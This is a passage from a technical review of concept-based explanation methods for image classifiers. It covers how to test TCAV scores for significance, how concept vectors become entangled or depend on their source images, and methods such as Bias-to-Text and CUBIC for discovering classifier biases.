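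Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels as negative controls, since a network can learn nothing real about melanoma from such labels. The test with generated images still found a significant positive effect in 13% of cases. Under the rule for recognising a feature detector, 4 of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors. Rahman and colleagues explain that their significance test treated each series of generated images as separate evidence. The test could therefore show that a particular network reacts to pigmentation, but many networks react to a visible change in a picture, whatever their training labels.

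Pfau and colleagues shuffle the concept labels to test whether the CAV is meaningful. Shuffling the class labels and retraining the network instead tests whether the response is larger than expected from a network that had learned nothing about the disease, but this takes much more computation. With only 18 retrained networks, even a melanoma classifier that responded more strongly than all of them would have a p-value of 1/19, or 0.053. The researchers also had to divide each response by the spread of that network's outputs. Their first shuffled-label network had seemed to pass as a negative control largely because its outputs hardly varied.

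### Why a score changes from run to run

Even for a concept with a real effect, the score depends on which random images the tester draws as negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau measured how a CAV becomes more stable with more random images. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, its variance (summed over all its entries) shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of a single image's sensitivity shrinks at the same rate.

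If the class has borderline images, the TCAV score may keep changing from run to run, however many random images are used. Suppose that 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a clearly positive sensitivity, and that the other 20 would have a sensitivity of exactly zero if the CAV were perfect. A real CAV is always slightly off, so each of the 20 comes out positive or negative by chance. If their gradients are similar, they all have the same sign in any given run, and the score is 0.8 in half of the runs and 1.0 in the other half. Sensitivities that are close to zero but not exactly zero would eventually keep the same sign across runs, but perhaps only with far more than the 300 random images that Wenkmann and Garreau tried.

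The variance of the average score falls in proportion to 1/*s*, where *s* is the number of independent runs. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.1 for one run and 0.02 for the average of 25. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by dividing a fixed stock of 2,000 random images among more and more runs, which made the average score steadily more stable.

Their advice to average several modest runs applies only to the TCAV score. When a stable direction is needed, for example to remove a concept from a network, they recommend computing one CAV as a difference of means with as many random images as possible. Doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long in their experiments. They give no universal numbers and advise working out the budget again for each new network, layer or software version.

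Their analysis treats the concept images as fixed, which leaves out a source of variation that may be larger. For a CAV computed as a difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the full variance:

variance of the CAV = spread of negatives / number of negatives + spread of concept images / number of concept images

If both spreads are 1 and there are 50 concept images, the variance is 0.040 with 50 negatives, 0.022 with 500 and 0.0202 with 5,000. Beyond a few hundred negatives, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 concept images, and only more concept images can reduce it. Adding negatives or runs won't reveal this uncertainty, which is also why the t-test is so easy to pass.

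### Letting uncertain images count for less

The other remedy is α-TCAV's smooth count, in which each image casts a vote between 0 and 1. In the version that Schnoor and colleagues consider the most principled, the vote depends on how large the sensitivity is compared with its standard error, meaning its typical error due to the choice of images for the CAV:

vote = Φ(sensitivity / standard error)

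Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. An image with a sensitivity of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.05 has a vote of Φ(0.02/0.05) = Φ(0.4) = 0.66, where TCAV would count it as 1. The class score is the average vote. If two more images have sensitivities of 0.15 and −0.05 and the same standard error, their votes are 1.00 and 0.16, and the class score for the three images is 0.60, compared with TCAV's 0.67.

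The standard error of the sensitivity differs from image to image, because an error in the CAV changes the sensitivity more when it lies along the direction in which the class score changes fastest. The tester estimates once how much the CAV varies in each direction, then combines that estimate with each image's gradient to get the image's standard error. If the errors are normally distributed and there was no reason beforehand to expect one sign over the other, the image's vote is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive.

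Schnoor and colleagues prefer a single CAV because dividing the images among several runs makes each run's CAV noisier, which moves the average score towards 0.5. For example, if an image's sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when the CAV uses all the images, it comes out positive 98% of the time. Splitting the images among four runs doubles the standard error, and each run then gives a positive result only 84% of the time. α-TCAV can reproduce the average of several runs from a single CAV by dividing the ratio in the formula by √(*s* − 1). In their model, the result has the same expected value as the average of *s* runs, and its variance is never larger. For a concept with no effect, the variance is about a third smaller.

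They tested this on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes, using three networks, ten attributes and ten classes of bird. For each combination they computed 250 CAVs from 40, 160 and 400 images. Ordinary TCAV scores varied the most throughout. Scores from the version of α-TCAV that imitates five runs varied the least and were close to the five-run averages. The ranking of the concepts barely changed, so a tester who only wants to know which concepts matter most gains little from switching to α-TCAV.

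Schnoor and colleagues compared the votes with the signs given by a CAV computed from a larger set of images. This checks whether a small sample predicts the result of a large one, but the experiment had no independent measure of what the networks relied on. They used two reference CAVs. One pooled all the birds. The other, the balanced reference, compared birds with and without the attribute within each species, so that an attribute common in a few species would not stand for those species. The two references sometimes gave very different results for the same attribute and class. The version of α-TCAV meant to give true probabilities worked well against the pooled reference but less well against the balanced one. With more images, some α-TCAV scores moved slightly further from the balanced reference because the CAV was settling on a different direction.

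A vote of 0.95 can also look significant when it is due to chance. For a meaningless concept, the ratio of sensitivity to standard error follows a bell curve around zero, so any vote between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and one vote in ten exceeds 0.9. Averaging over a class does not necessarily remove this chance variation, because all the images share one CAV and their votes can rise and fall together. α-TCAV makes a score steadier and better reflects its uncertainty, but the tester still needs a null distribution to decide whether the score differs from chance.

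### Testing by betting

Teneggi and Sulam take a different approach, in which nobody moves the activations. They measure how much of each concept an image contains, by comparing the network's representation of the image with the concept's vector. Then they test whether the network's output for a class varies with that amount. They define three null hypotheses, each of which says that a concept is unimportant in a particular sense:

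- Across all images, the output is independent of the amount of the concept.
- Across all images, the output is independent of the amount of the concept once one knows the amounts of all the other concepts on the list.
- For one particular image, with a few of its other concepts held fixed, also fixing this concept at its observed amount makes no difference to the outputs one would expect.

Their example of why the other concepts matter is a dog classifier. Photographs of dogs often contain sticks, so the "dog" output will tend to be higher when there is a stick, even if the network ignores the stick. If the list includes "tail" and "paws", the stick may add no further information, and a test of the second hypothesis then correctly does not flag it. But conditioning on other concepts can also make the test miss a cue the network uses. If "striped" and "black and white" nearly always occur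 together, neither adds much information given the other, so the test may flag neither even though the network relies on what they share.

The test itself is a game. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in every round:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × payoff)

Both the stake and the payoff lie between −1 and 1. To test the first hypothesis, the program takes two images in each round and swaps their concept amounts to make two false pairs of output and amount. The bettor wins if a rule learned in earlier rounds distinguishes the real pairs from the false ones. If the output is independent of the concept, real and false pairs look alike and the average payoff is zero. To test the second hypothesis, the program replaces the concept's amount with one typical given the image's other concepts.

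When the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so reaching 20 counts as significant at the 0.05 level. A bettor who gains 20% a round has 18.5 after round 16 and 22.2 after round 17, so the test ends there. At 10% a round, the test would take 32 rounds. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly they reach the threshold, although they have not proved that this order is reliable. The tester can check the result after every round and stop at any time, whereas doing this with an ordinary t-test would inflate the false-alarm rate.

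When testing several concepts, the procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. With 20 concepts, the first accepted must reach a wealth of 20 × 20 = 400, the second 200, the third 133, and so on. A Bonferroni correction would require 400 for every concept. If wealth grows 20% a round, it takes 33 rounds to reach 400, compared with 17 to reach the 20 required when testing a single concept.

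### What the bets found

Teneggi and Sulam first tried the tests on a network that counted coloured digits in artificial pictures with over 99% accuracy. They made the number of red threes depend on the numbers of green fives and orange threes, but not on blue twos or purple sevens. With enough pictures, the tests recovered this pattern and kept false alarms within the 5% limit. The second test wrongly ranked blue twos above green fives when it had only 100 pictures. When it used a linear kernel, an unsuitable measure of similarity, it found almost nothing with any number of pictures.

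The same experiment reveals a limit of the whole approach, which can identify a feature as important even if the network doesn't use it. For pictures with orange threes, the third test found green fives important for the predicted number of red threes, whereas Grad-CAM's heat maps marked only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam count this against the heat maps. But a network that counts red threes correctly doesn't need to look at green fives. Its output would vary with the number of green fives anyway, because the true number of red threes does. The heat maps may therefore have correctly shown what the network used, even if the test was also correct in finding that the two counts are related.

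They then tested eight networks that match pictures with text, such as CLIP, on photographs of animals. For each of ten species they chose 20 attributes, ten common in that species and ten absent from it. Of the ten attributes that each test ranked highest, 65% were present in the species for the first hypothesis and 57% for the second. Random picks would give 50%, so these results are modest, although a network may also use the absence of an attribute as a cue.

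The test for single images did much better on bird photographs. Its F1 score, which is 1 when a test flags all the attributes that are present and no others, was 0.93 with one other attribute held fixed and 0.88 with four. This task was easier because Teneggi and Sulam chose present attributes that were especially typical of the species and took the attributes from human labels instead of estimating them from the network. They had no such labels for Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Pairs of networks agreed on whether a concept was important 71% of the time on Imagenette, compared with 96% for the birds.

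The 5% guarantee for the second and third hypotheses also depends on knowing which concept amounts, or which internal representations, are typical given the other concepts. The tester has to estimate this from data, which is feasible for about 20 concepts but gets harder with more. A bad estimate could produce false alarms. The concept must also be well represented in the network's activations, and the method does not check that it is.

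### Choosing a test

The permutation test is the best default for an ordinary audit, which checks whether a concept consistently moves a class score. It works on an existing network, and its false-alarm rate on negative controls was far lower than the t-test's. The tester should choose all the concepts and layers beforehand, correct for the number tested, and report the effect size, since a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

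α-TCAV is more useful when the score itself matters, for example to compare two versions of a classifier. Averaging several runs is a reasonable alternative for anyone who wants to keep the original TCAV score. In both cases, a tester who can afford more labelling should spend it on concept images.

Testing by betting suits questions about the output alone, such as whether a classifier's scores still vary with gender after accounting for clothing and background. If they do, the tester has a reason to investigate but has not shown that the classifier uses gender. Showing that requires changing gender and checking whether the scores change.

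When a hospital or regulator will act on the result, it is worth training a few control networks of the same type, some on the suspected cue and some on shuffled labels, and running the whole test on them first. If Rahman and colleagues had relied on their single shuffled-label network, they would have missed how often their test found effects in networks that had learned nothing about melanoma.

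## Checking that the concept means what its label says

A permutation test can show that a CAV labelled "striped" captures a real pattern in a network's activations, but not that the pattern represents stripes. For example, if the CAV partly represents shirts, shuffling the labels will not reveal it.

Testers often take the accuracy of the linear classifier as evidence that a CAV fits its label. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, checked this by training classifiers on pictures that didn't contain the concept. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more pictures without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them as horses. Then they trained a second classifier to tell those 50 from other pictures without horses. Across 148 kinds of object, the second classifiers recognised the real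 object with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers and 50% for guessing.

The two sets of CAVs also pointed in similar directions. For CAVs of length 1, cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 when the CAVs point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two CAVs for the same object had an average similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet".

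Some of this resemblance was unavoidable, because the researchers chose pictures that the first classifier scored as horse-like, and cows share real features with horses, such as four legs. Even so, an accuracy of about 80% is weak evidence of what a CAV means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose measuring accuracy on hard examples, comparing the CAV's response with the outline of the object, and checking that the CAV still works when the pictures are altered.

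### One CAV, several concepts

Entanglement is easiest to study when the tester controls which concepts appear together. *Explaining Explainability* therefore introduced Elements, a collection of computer-drawn pictures. Each picture is 256 pixels wide and contains four objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. Its 69 classes are all the combinations of two or three of these, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", and one picture can belong to several classes. A network must distinguish all the concepts to get every class right, so the researchers know roughly what an accurate network must be using.

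They trained networks on three versions of the simple dataset. In the first, every combination was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be blue or green. In the third, every triangle was red and no other shape was.

To find entangled concepts, they made a similarity matrix with a row and a column for each concept. Each cell holds the average cosine similarity between two concepts' CAVs. The diagonal compares CAVs for the same concept made with different random negatives, so it shows how similar CAVs can be expected to be given the random variation between runs. "Red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as "red" was to itself. Colours often had negative similarities to one another, so the CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

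Entangled concepts can distort a TCAV score. Suppose one activation responds to red and another to triangles, and the CAV for "red" is (0.8, 0.6) because the two concepts are entangled. A class whose logit depends only on triangles has a gradient of (0, 1). Its sensitivity to "red" is 0.6 for every picture, so "red" gets a TCAV score of 1 even though the logit does not depend on colour.

The experiment produced the same pattern. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers in the first version, but "red" did too in the second. The researchers call the score for "red" misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. That shows the network did not need red, but it could still have used it as extra evidence, since red always indicated a triangle in the second version. A better test would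 be to show the network a striped red square, which it had never seen in training.

The matrix is harder to interpret for real photographs. In ResNet-50, the concepts most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", but many of the hedge pictures included a path or road. The similarity could come from the concept set, the network or both. A shared negative set can also make CAVs similar, which probably explains why concepts with opposite meanings appeared similar when the researchers re-tested a melanoma classifier. The matrix can only reveal entanglement between concepts the tester included.

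### Separating entangled concepts

The simplest remedy is a better concept set, for example one with as many blue triangles as red ones. When such pictures do not exist, *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the finished CAVs by adding a penalty for those that are not at right angles to one another, while trying to keep each one pointing towards its concept. This makes sense for concepts linked only by accident. It is more doubtful for "beard" and "male", which are related in meaning, so the correct directions may not be at right angles.

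Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that testing concepts one at a time is the underlying mistake. Their method, ICON, analyzes all the concepts and class labels together to calculate how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. It first combines them into components that do not overlap. It then divides each component's share of the variation among the original concepts, giving any shared part to the strongest contributor. ICON keeps the variation that no concept explains in a separate category, and a large remainder is a sign that the list of concepts may be missing something.

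The researchers tested ICON on skin cancer classifiers, using pictures with an added image of a microscope lens. They audited one network trained without the lens, using sets of pictures in which the lens's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always gave the lens less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers. The share from a simple linear classifier rose to as much as 12%, and the scores from two kinds of CAV stayed high. With nine artefacts and nine classes on the list, equal shares would be 5.6% each. In networks trained with the lens on up to 90% of the melanoma pictures, ICON's share for the lens rose to 43% at the logit.

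This is good evidence that a CAV can reflect correlations in the tester's pictures instead of the cues the network uses. It isn't quite certain that the value should be zero, though, since a network can react to something new if it resembles something familiar. ICON could also miss a cue that the network uses if that cue overlaps with a stronger one. In simulations with known answers, its error in assigning shares of importance was 0.22 and 0.34 at two internal layers, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong. The best of seven other methods scored 0.39 and 0.52, so ICON is an improvement, but its percentages are still rough.

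### Models built on concepts

Correlated concepts are a problem even when developers build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts, such as "black bill", and then chooses the class from those predictions alone, which is meant to show people the reasons for its decision. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, erased the bill from a photograph of a bird, and the model still reported features of the bill with high confidence. It still reported two of those features when they erased the whole head.

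To find out why, they drew pictures containing two to four of six solid shapes and varied how often a torus (a ring) appeared together with an icosphere (a ball made of flat faces). They tested the models on pictures where the shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy for the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. The model had learned the easier shape and used it to predict the other.

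A correlation between two concepts could also reduce accuracy on a third. When cubes always appeared with toruses, accuracy fell to 44.0% for cubes and 77.2% for cylinders. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, which the model fails to learn if it never has to recognise cubes.

None of this shows up on an ordinary test set, because it has the same correlations as the training data. Heidemann and colleagues therefore split the test pictures into those with both concepts or neither, and those with exactly one. A model that has learned both concepts should do about equally well on the two groups. The same comparison would work for the linear classifier behind a CAV.

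Comparing accuracies can point to the wrong concept, however. On traffic signs, accuracy for the digit 2 was lower in pictures with only one of the digits 1 and 2, while accuracy for 1 hardly differed between these pictures and the others. Yet erasing the 1 barely changed either prediction, and erasing the 2 changed both. The model seemed to have learned more about the 2 than the 1, or to be relying on some other correlated feature. Erasing the concept is therefore worth doing as well as comparing accuracies.

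If developers can retrain the model, it helps to give more weight to pictures that contain only one of the two concepts. When the two concepts had a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%.

### Different pictures of the same concept

A CAV also depends on where its pictures come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They made CAVs for 32 concepts twice, once from the ADE20k dataset and once from Pascal. The linear classifiers worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was only 0.087. The highest was 0.267, for "ceiling", and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

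These figures are very low. The layer has 512 activations, and in a space of that size two random directions usually have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09. The pictures may explain part of the difference. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

The method may also explain some of the low similarity between CAVs. When many activations carry similar information, a linear classifier can separate the same pictures with different weights. Comparing CAVs trained on two halves of the same collection would show how much similarity to expect. Different CAVs can also give the same TCAV score, so low similarity is a reason to check whether the scores differ.

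Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same problem in two other kinds of explanation. The first predicted the network's output from the objects in a picture. With ADE20k, it explained the output "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards, but with Pascal it used playthings and roads. The second labelled single network units with the concept they respond to most. Of 123 units, 69 got very different labels from the two datasets, such as "pool table" and "horse" for the same unit.

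They advise using concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. To measure this resemblance, they retrained only the network's last layer on each collection of concept pictures, using the network's own predictions as labels. The retrained layer reproduced 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. An explanation that uses only a short list of concepts is unlikely to do better, because the retrained layer had access to the same activations as the original.

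### Concepts that are harder than the class

Saying that a network recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs assumes that it can recognise bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this using average precision, normalised to account for some things being rarer than others. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, compared with 37.5% for the scenes that researchers use them to explain. For bird attributes, the median was 2.3%, compared with 65.9% for bird species.

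For each of ten scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts in the explanation was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

The comparison favours the scenes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while only a linear classifier on top of the finished network was trained to recognise the concepts. A network can also combine several weak signs, none of which would reliably identify an object alone. A low score for "bathtub" therefore does not rule out that bathtubs matter, but it does make it unlikely that the network classifies a scene as a bathroom by first recognising the bathtub. A tester should prefer concepts that the network recognises easily.

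### Different layers, different effects

CAVs for the same concept at two layers need not have the same effect on the network. Many networks contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose adding a CAV raises an activation by 1 just before this step. The step's output then rises by 1 if the activation was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and not at all if it was −3. No single vector added after the step can produce all three changes.

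*Explaining Explainability* proves a general version of this. Two CAVs in different layers can match for every possible input only if the part of the network between them is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. Real networks are very unlikely to meet that condition. In the experiments, even vectors optimised to match an earlier CAV did not match it completely.

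As a result, TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other. On Elements, "cross" counted in favour of "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, although the linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at both layers. In ResNet-50, stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but seemed irrelevant at earlier ones.

The researchers measured how often this happens with a consistency score:

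consistency = |2 × (share of layers where the concept scores above random CAVs − 0.5)|

The result is 1 if all the layers agree, 0.5 if six of eight are on the same side, and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50 across 16 concepts and six classes. If the eight layers' sides were chosen at random, the average would be about 0.27. So the layers usually agree, but 23% of the results on Elements and 14% of those for ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower.

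One likely reason is that each layer represents a different part of the concept. When the researchers generated pictures to match the CAV for "car", those from earlier layers contained box-like shapes and those from later layers contained recognisable sections of cars. The remedy is to test several layers and draw no conclusion about the direction of an effect if it differs between them. Pfau and colleagues give the same advice for RCAV, where six of seven concepts kept the same sign across layers. They also found that RCAV's class scores grew towards the output because the rest of the network becomes closer to linear, so a larger score at a late layer does not mean the concept matters more there.

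### Where the concept appears

In a convolutional network, a CAV has a separate weight for every position in every grid of activations. If the stripes in a concept set are always on the left, the CAV will mean "stripes on the left".

A CAV's spatial norms show whether it depends on where the concept appears in the picture. For each position, the tester squares the weights from all the grids, adds them up and takes the square root. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.8 on the left and both 0 on the right, the norms are 1 and 0, and nothing on the right can affect the score. Experiments confirmed this dependence on position with concept sets that showed a colour or texture in only one part of the picture. With ordinary sets, single CAVs still had uneven norms, but the pattern changed with the random negative examples and disappeared in the average.

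They also trained a network on classes that depend on position. For "striped triangles on the left", the concepts "stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left" had high scores, while the versions on the right often scored no better than random CAVs. Here the dependence on position was correct, and the CAVs helped reveal it. A vision transformer also gave different scores for left and right, though the differences were smaller and spatial norms cannot display them.

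Whether a CAV should be sensitive to position depends on what the tester wants to know. For "striped", it helps to flip the concept pictures at random or average the weights over all positions. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that CAVs that ignore position generally fit their labels better. But if the cue is a copyright tag in the bottom left corner, its position is part of the cue, and averaging over positions could hide the shortcut.

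### When no single direction fits

All these remedies assume that some direction in the activations stands for the concept. The assumption fails if adding stripes moves a shirt's activations one way and a shoe's another. Pfau and colleagues checked this in their appendix. They computed the difference in activations between each picture and its edited copy, then used singular value decomposition to find the single direction that best reproduces all the differences.

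For example, if the edit moves one picture by (1, 0) and another by (0.6, 0.8), the best direction lies halfway between the two movements and accounts for 80% of the squared movement. If the movements are equally long and at right angles, no direction accounts for more than half.

| Layer, from early to late | Clothing textures | Slide contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 24% | 50% |
| Mixed 5c | 40% | 37% |
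| Mixed 6d | 40% | 80% |
| Mixed 7b | 44% | 84% |

The table gives the accuracy of the best single direction. The formula printed in the paper gives the error instead, but Pfau and colleagues treat higher figures as better, and their conclusions make sense only if the figures are accuracies. They use the lower figures for textures to explain why RCAV did worse on clothes than on tissue slides.

That is plausible for the difference between the datasets, but the check does not predict which layer will work. For slide contrast, RCAV ordered image pairs better at the layer with 37% than at the layer with 80%. The check also ignores signs. If an edit moved half the pictures by (1, 0) and the other half by (−1, 0), the check would give a perfect result, although no CAV could describe both movements. A tester should therefore confirm that most of the differences point the same way.

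Pfau and colleagues considered the check impractical for ordinary use because testers lacked edited copies of their pictures, but image-editing models can now make these copies. A tester who has them can also measure the concept's effect directly, without a CAV. The check is therefore most useful on a small sample of pictures, to decide whether a CAV is good enough to use on the rest.

*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) responds to the problem by representing a concept as a region of the activation space, which can have a curved boundary, instead of a single direction. In its experiments, regions captured how concepts were spread through the space better than CAVs did, and the resulting explanations agreed more with human annotations. However, a curved boundary can also fit chance patterns in a small set of concept examples more easily, and it does not address entanglement.

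### Before reporting a score

- Look at pictures that match the CAV strongly, moderately and weakly, because the best matches alone can be flattering.
- Test the linear classifier on pictures where the concept appears without its usual companions, and on pictures of the companions without the concept.
- Compare the CAV with those for related concepts, and check whether they share a negative set.
- Repeat the test with concept pictures from another source.
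- Check that the network recognises the concept at least as easily as the class.
- Report several layers, including any that disagree.
- Map the spatial norms if the network is convolutional.
- Edit a few pictures to add the concept, and check that their activations move in roughly the direction of the CAV.

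## Searching for biases nobody has named

Every test so far starts with a concept the tester has chosen. No tester would have listed "padding at the edge of the picture" as a concept for aeroplanes, yet one of Lapuschkin and colleagues' networks relied on it. Several newer methods generate concepts to test from the classifier's errors, its internal numbers, labels attached to pictures, or experiments designed by an AI agent.

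### Two collections with a known bias

Most developers of these methods test them on CelebA and Waterbirds, because they already know which bias the method should find. CelebA's celebrity faces come with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person wears a hat. The classifier must predict whether someone is blond. Few of the blond people are men, so it can use gender as a shortcut, and it tends to label blond men as not blond.

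Waterbirds consists of birds from CUB-200-2011 pasted onto photographs of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, but in the test set half do.

Average accuracy hides both biases, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test pictures, such as blond men and blond women. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) lists an ordinary classifier's accuracy on CelebA as 94.9% on average and 47.7% in the worst group. On Waterbirds, the figures are 97.3% and 62.6%.

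These are fairly easy tests. "Man" and "water" are everyday words, and a developer can keep adjusting a method until it finds them. Passing them is only weak evidence that a method would find a cue as obscure as padding.

### Starting from the errors

Kim and colleagues' method, Bias-to-Text, looks for what a classifier's mistakes have in common. One model writes a caption for each misclassified picture of a class, and a program extracts up to 20 keywords from the captions. CLIP then measures how well each keyword fits the pictures:

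score = average similarity to the misclassified pictures − average similarity to the correctly classified ones

The word "bird" fits both groups equally well, so it scores about zero. A keyword with a high score is typical of the errors and usually names the opposite of the shortcut. For example, a classifier that treats "woman" as evidence of blond hair makes its mistakes on men.

| Class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy for the keyword's subgroup | Accuracy for the class |
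|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | man | 1.22 | 38.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond | player | 0.42 | 27.8% | 86.0% |
| Blond | actress | −1.28 | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Ant | flower | 1.03 | 20.9% | 30.0% |
| Horizontal bar | playground | 5.09 | 9.5% | 70.8% |

The last two rows come from ImageNet, where the classifier mistook ants near flowers for bees and horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings. "Player" has the lowest accuracy of the blond keywords but only a modest score. Most of the players are presumably male athletes, so the keyword may reflect the same gender bias.

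On Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on pictures that resemble the keyword. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the score and the accuracy both come from the same CLIP similarities, and both measure whether misclassified pictures resemble the keyword more than correctly classified ones do.

Retraining provides better evidence. Kim and colleagues used the keywords to sort the training pictures into groups, then trained a new classifier with a method that concentrates on whichever group the classifier does worst on. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.4% on CelebA and 90.7% on Waterbirds. The same method reached 90.0% and 89.9% with the true group labels, so sorting by keyword had produced the right groups.

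Not every keyword points to a shortcut. "Bee" came up for pictures labelled "fly" because some of those pictures really show bees. In Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from richer and poorer countries, the keywords included "fire" for stoves and "cave" for wardrobes. "Cave" appeared because the captioning model misread a dark room. Fire is a normal part of a traditional stove, so the classifier's problem is probably too few such stoves in its training data.

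Bias-to-Text needs test pictures that break the usual link between the cue and the label. If every blond person in the test set were a woman, there would be no errors on blond men to caption. The captions also have to mention the cue, and a captioning model is unlikely to mention padding or a scanner's contrast setting. The captions for chest X-rays were useless, with one describing a "broken nose".

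### Looking inside the model

ACE (2019), by Ghorbani and colleagues, was an early attempt to find concepts without a list prepared in advance. It cuts pictures into segments, groups the segments that look alike, and runs TCAV on each group. A person still has to name the resulting sets of image patches. In *What do You Mean?* (2021), Balayn, Soilis and colleagues found that the groups tended to reflect simple properties such as colour, and that ACE missed concepts made up of several parts.

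Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), in *CUBIC*, avoid the naming problem by starting from words. Their method works on a linear classifier that someone has trained on CLIP's image vectors to separate two classes. They extracted about 160,000 phrases from a large collection of picture captions. For each phrase, they compute how CLIP's text vector moves when they add the phrase to a general word for everything in the dataset, for example from "person" to "person, blond hair". They then compare that movement with the direction that separates the two classes:

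score = *n* · (vector for "person, blond hair" − vector for "person") / length of that difference

Here *n* is the vector of length 1 that points from the first class to the second. If *n* is (1, 0) and adding "blond hair" moves the vector by (0.3, 0.4), the length of that change is 0.5 and the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A positive score means the phrase moves the vector towards the second class, and a negative one towards the first. This is TCAV's concept sensitivity with a CAV made from words, and like TextCAVs it needs no test pictures.

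To test CUBIC, Méndez and colleagues made thousands of biased versions of CelebA by removing pictures until one attribute, such as glasses, was correlated with another, such as a hat. They trained a classifier on each version and used the labels to measure its true bias, defined as half the difference between an attribute's effects on accuracy in the two classes. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of waterbirds on water and 50% on land, but 50% of landbirds on water and 90% on land. A water background raises accuracy by 40 points for waterbirds and lowers it by 40 for landbirds, so the bias is 40 on a scale from −100 to 100.

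The table shows how often the most biasing attribute was among a method's top answers when neither method had a list of candidates.

| | CelebA: CUBIC | CelebA: Bias-to-Text | Waterbirds: CUBIC | Waterbirds: Bias-to-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 21.3% | 4.4% | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| Top three | 32.4% | 9.3% | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| Top five | 37.3% | 14.5% | 70.8% | 62.5% |

CUBIC's lead on CelebA is large, though it still missed the main bias more than half the time. The Waterbirds columns hardly differ. There were only 12 classifiers, each with two classes to check, so 29.2% and 33.3% are 7 and 8 cases out of 24.

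CUBIC is better at comparing classifiers. When Méndez and colleagues followed one concept across versions of a classifier with more and less bias, the rank correlation between CUBIC's score and the true bias was above 0.95 in almost 80% of cases. But a score near zero does not rule out bias. For one Waterbirds classifier, the true effect of a water background was −11.4 and the score was −0.002.

Searching through so many phrases also makes high scores likely by chance. CLIP's vectors here have 512 dimensions, and the highest score among 160,000 random directions would be about 0.19. Two of the strongest concepts that Méndez and colleagues report for Waterbirds are "yellow forest" at −0.190 and "presidential yacht" at 0.164. Phrases are not random directions, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce concepts that match forests and water so closely. Still, a tester who finds one odd phrase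 near the top of the list should test it separately before concluding that the classifier relies on it.

### Following the class weights

BEE also works on a linear classifier built on CLIP, but it handles many classes and takes its phrases from captions of the training pictures. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, start each class's weights at CLIP's vector for the class name, such as "fire truck". Training moves the weights towards whatever helps to predict the label, which may include things that merely appear alongside fire trucks. After training, the researchers remove phrases that name a class and score the rest:

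score = similarity to this class's weights − lowest similarity to any class's weights

If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 to "fire truck" and its lowest similarity to any class is 0.05, its score is the difference, 0.25. The program sorts the scores and cuts the list where the curve of sorted scores falls furthest below a straight line between the curve's ends.

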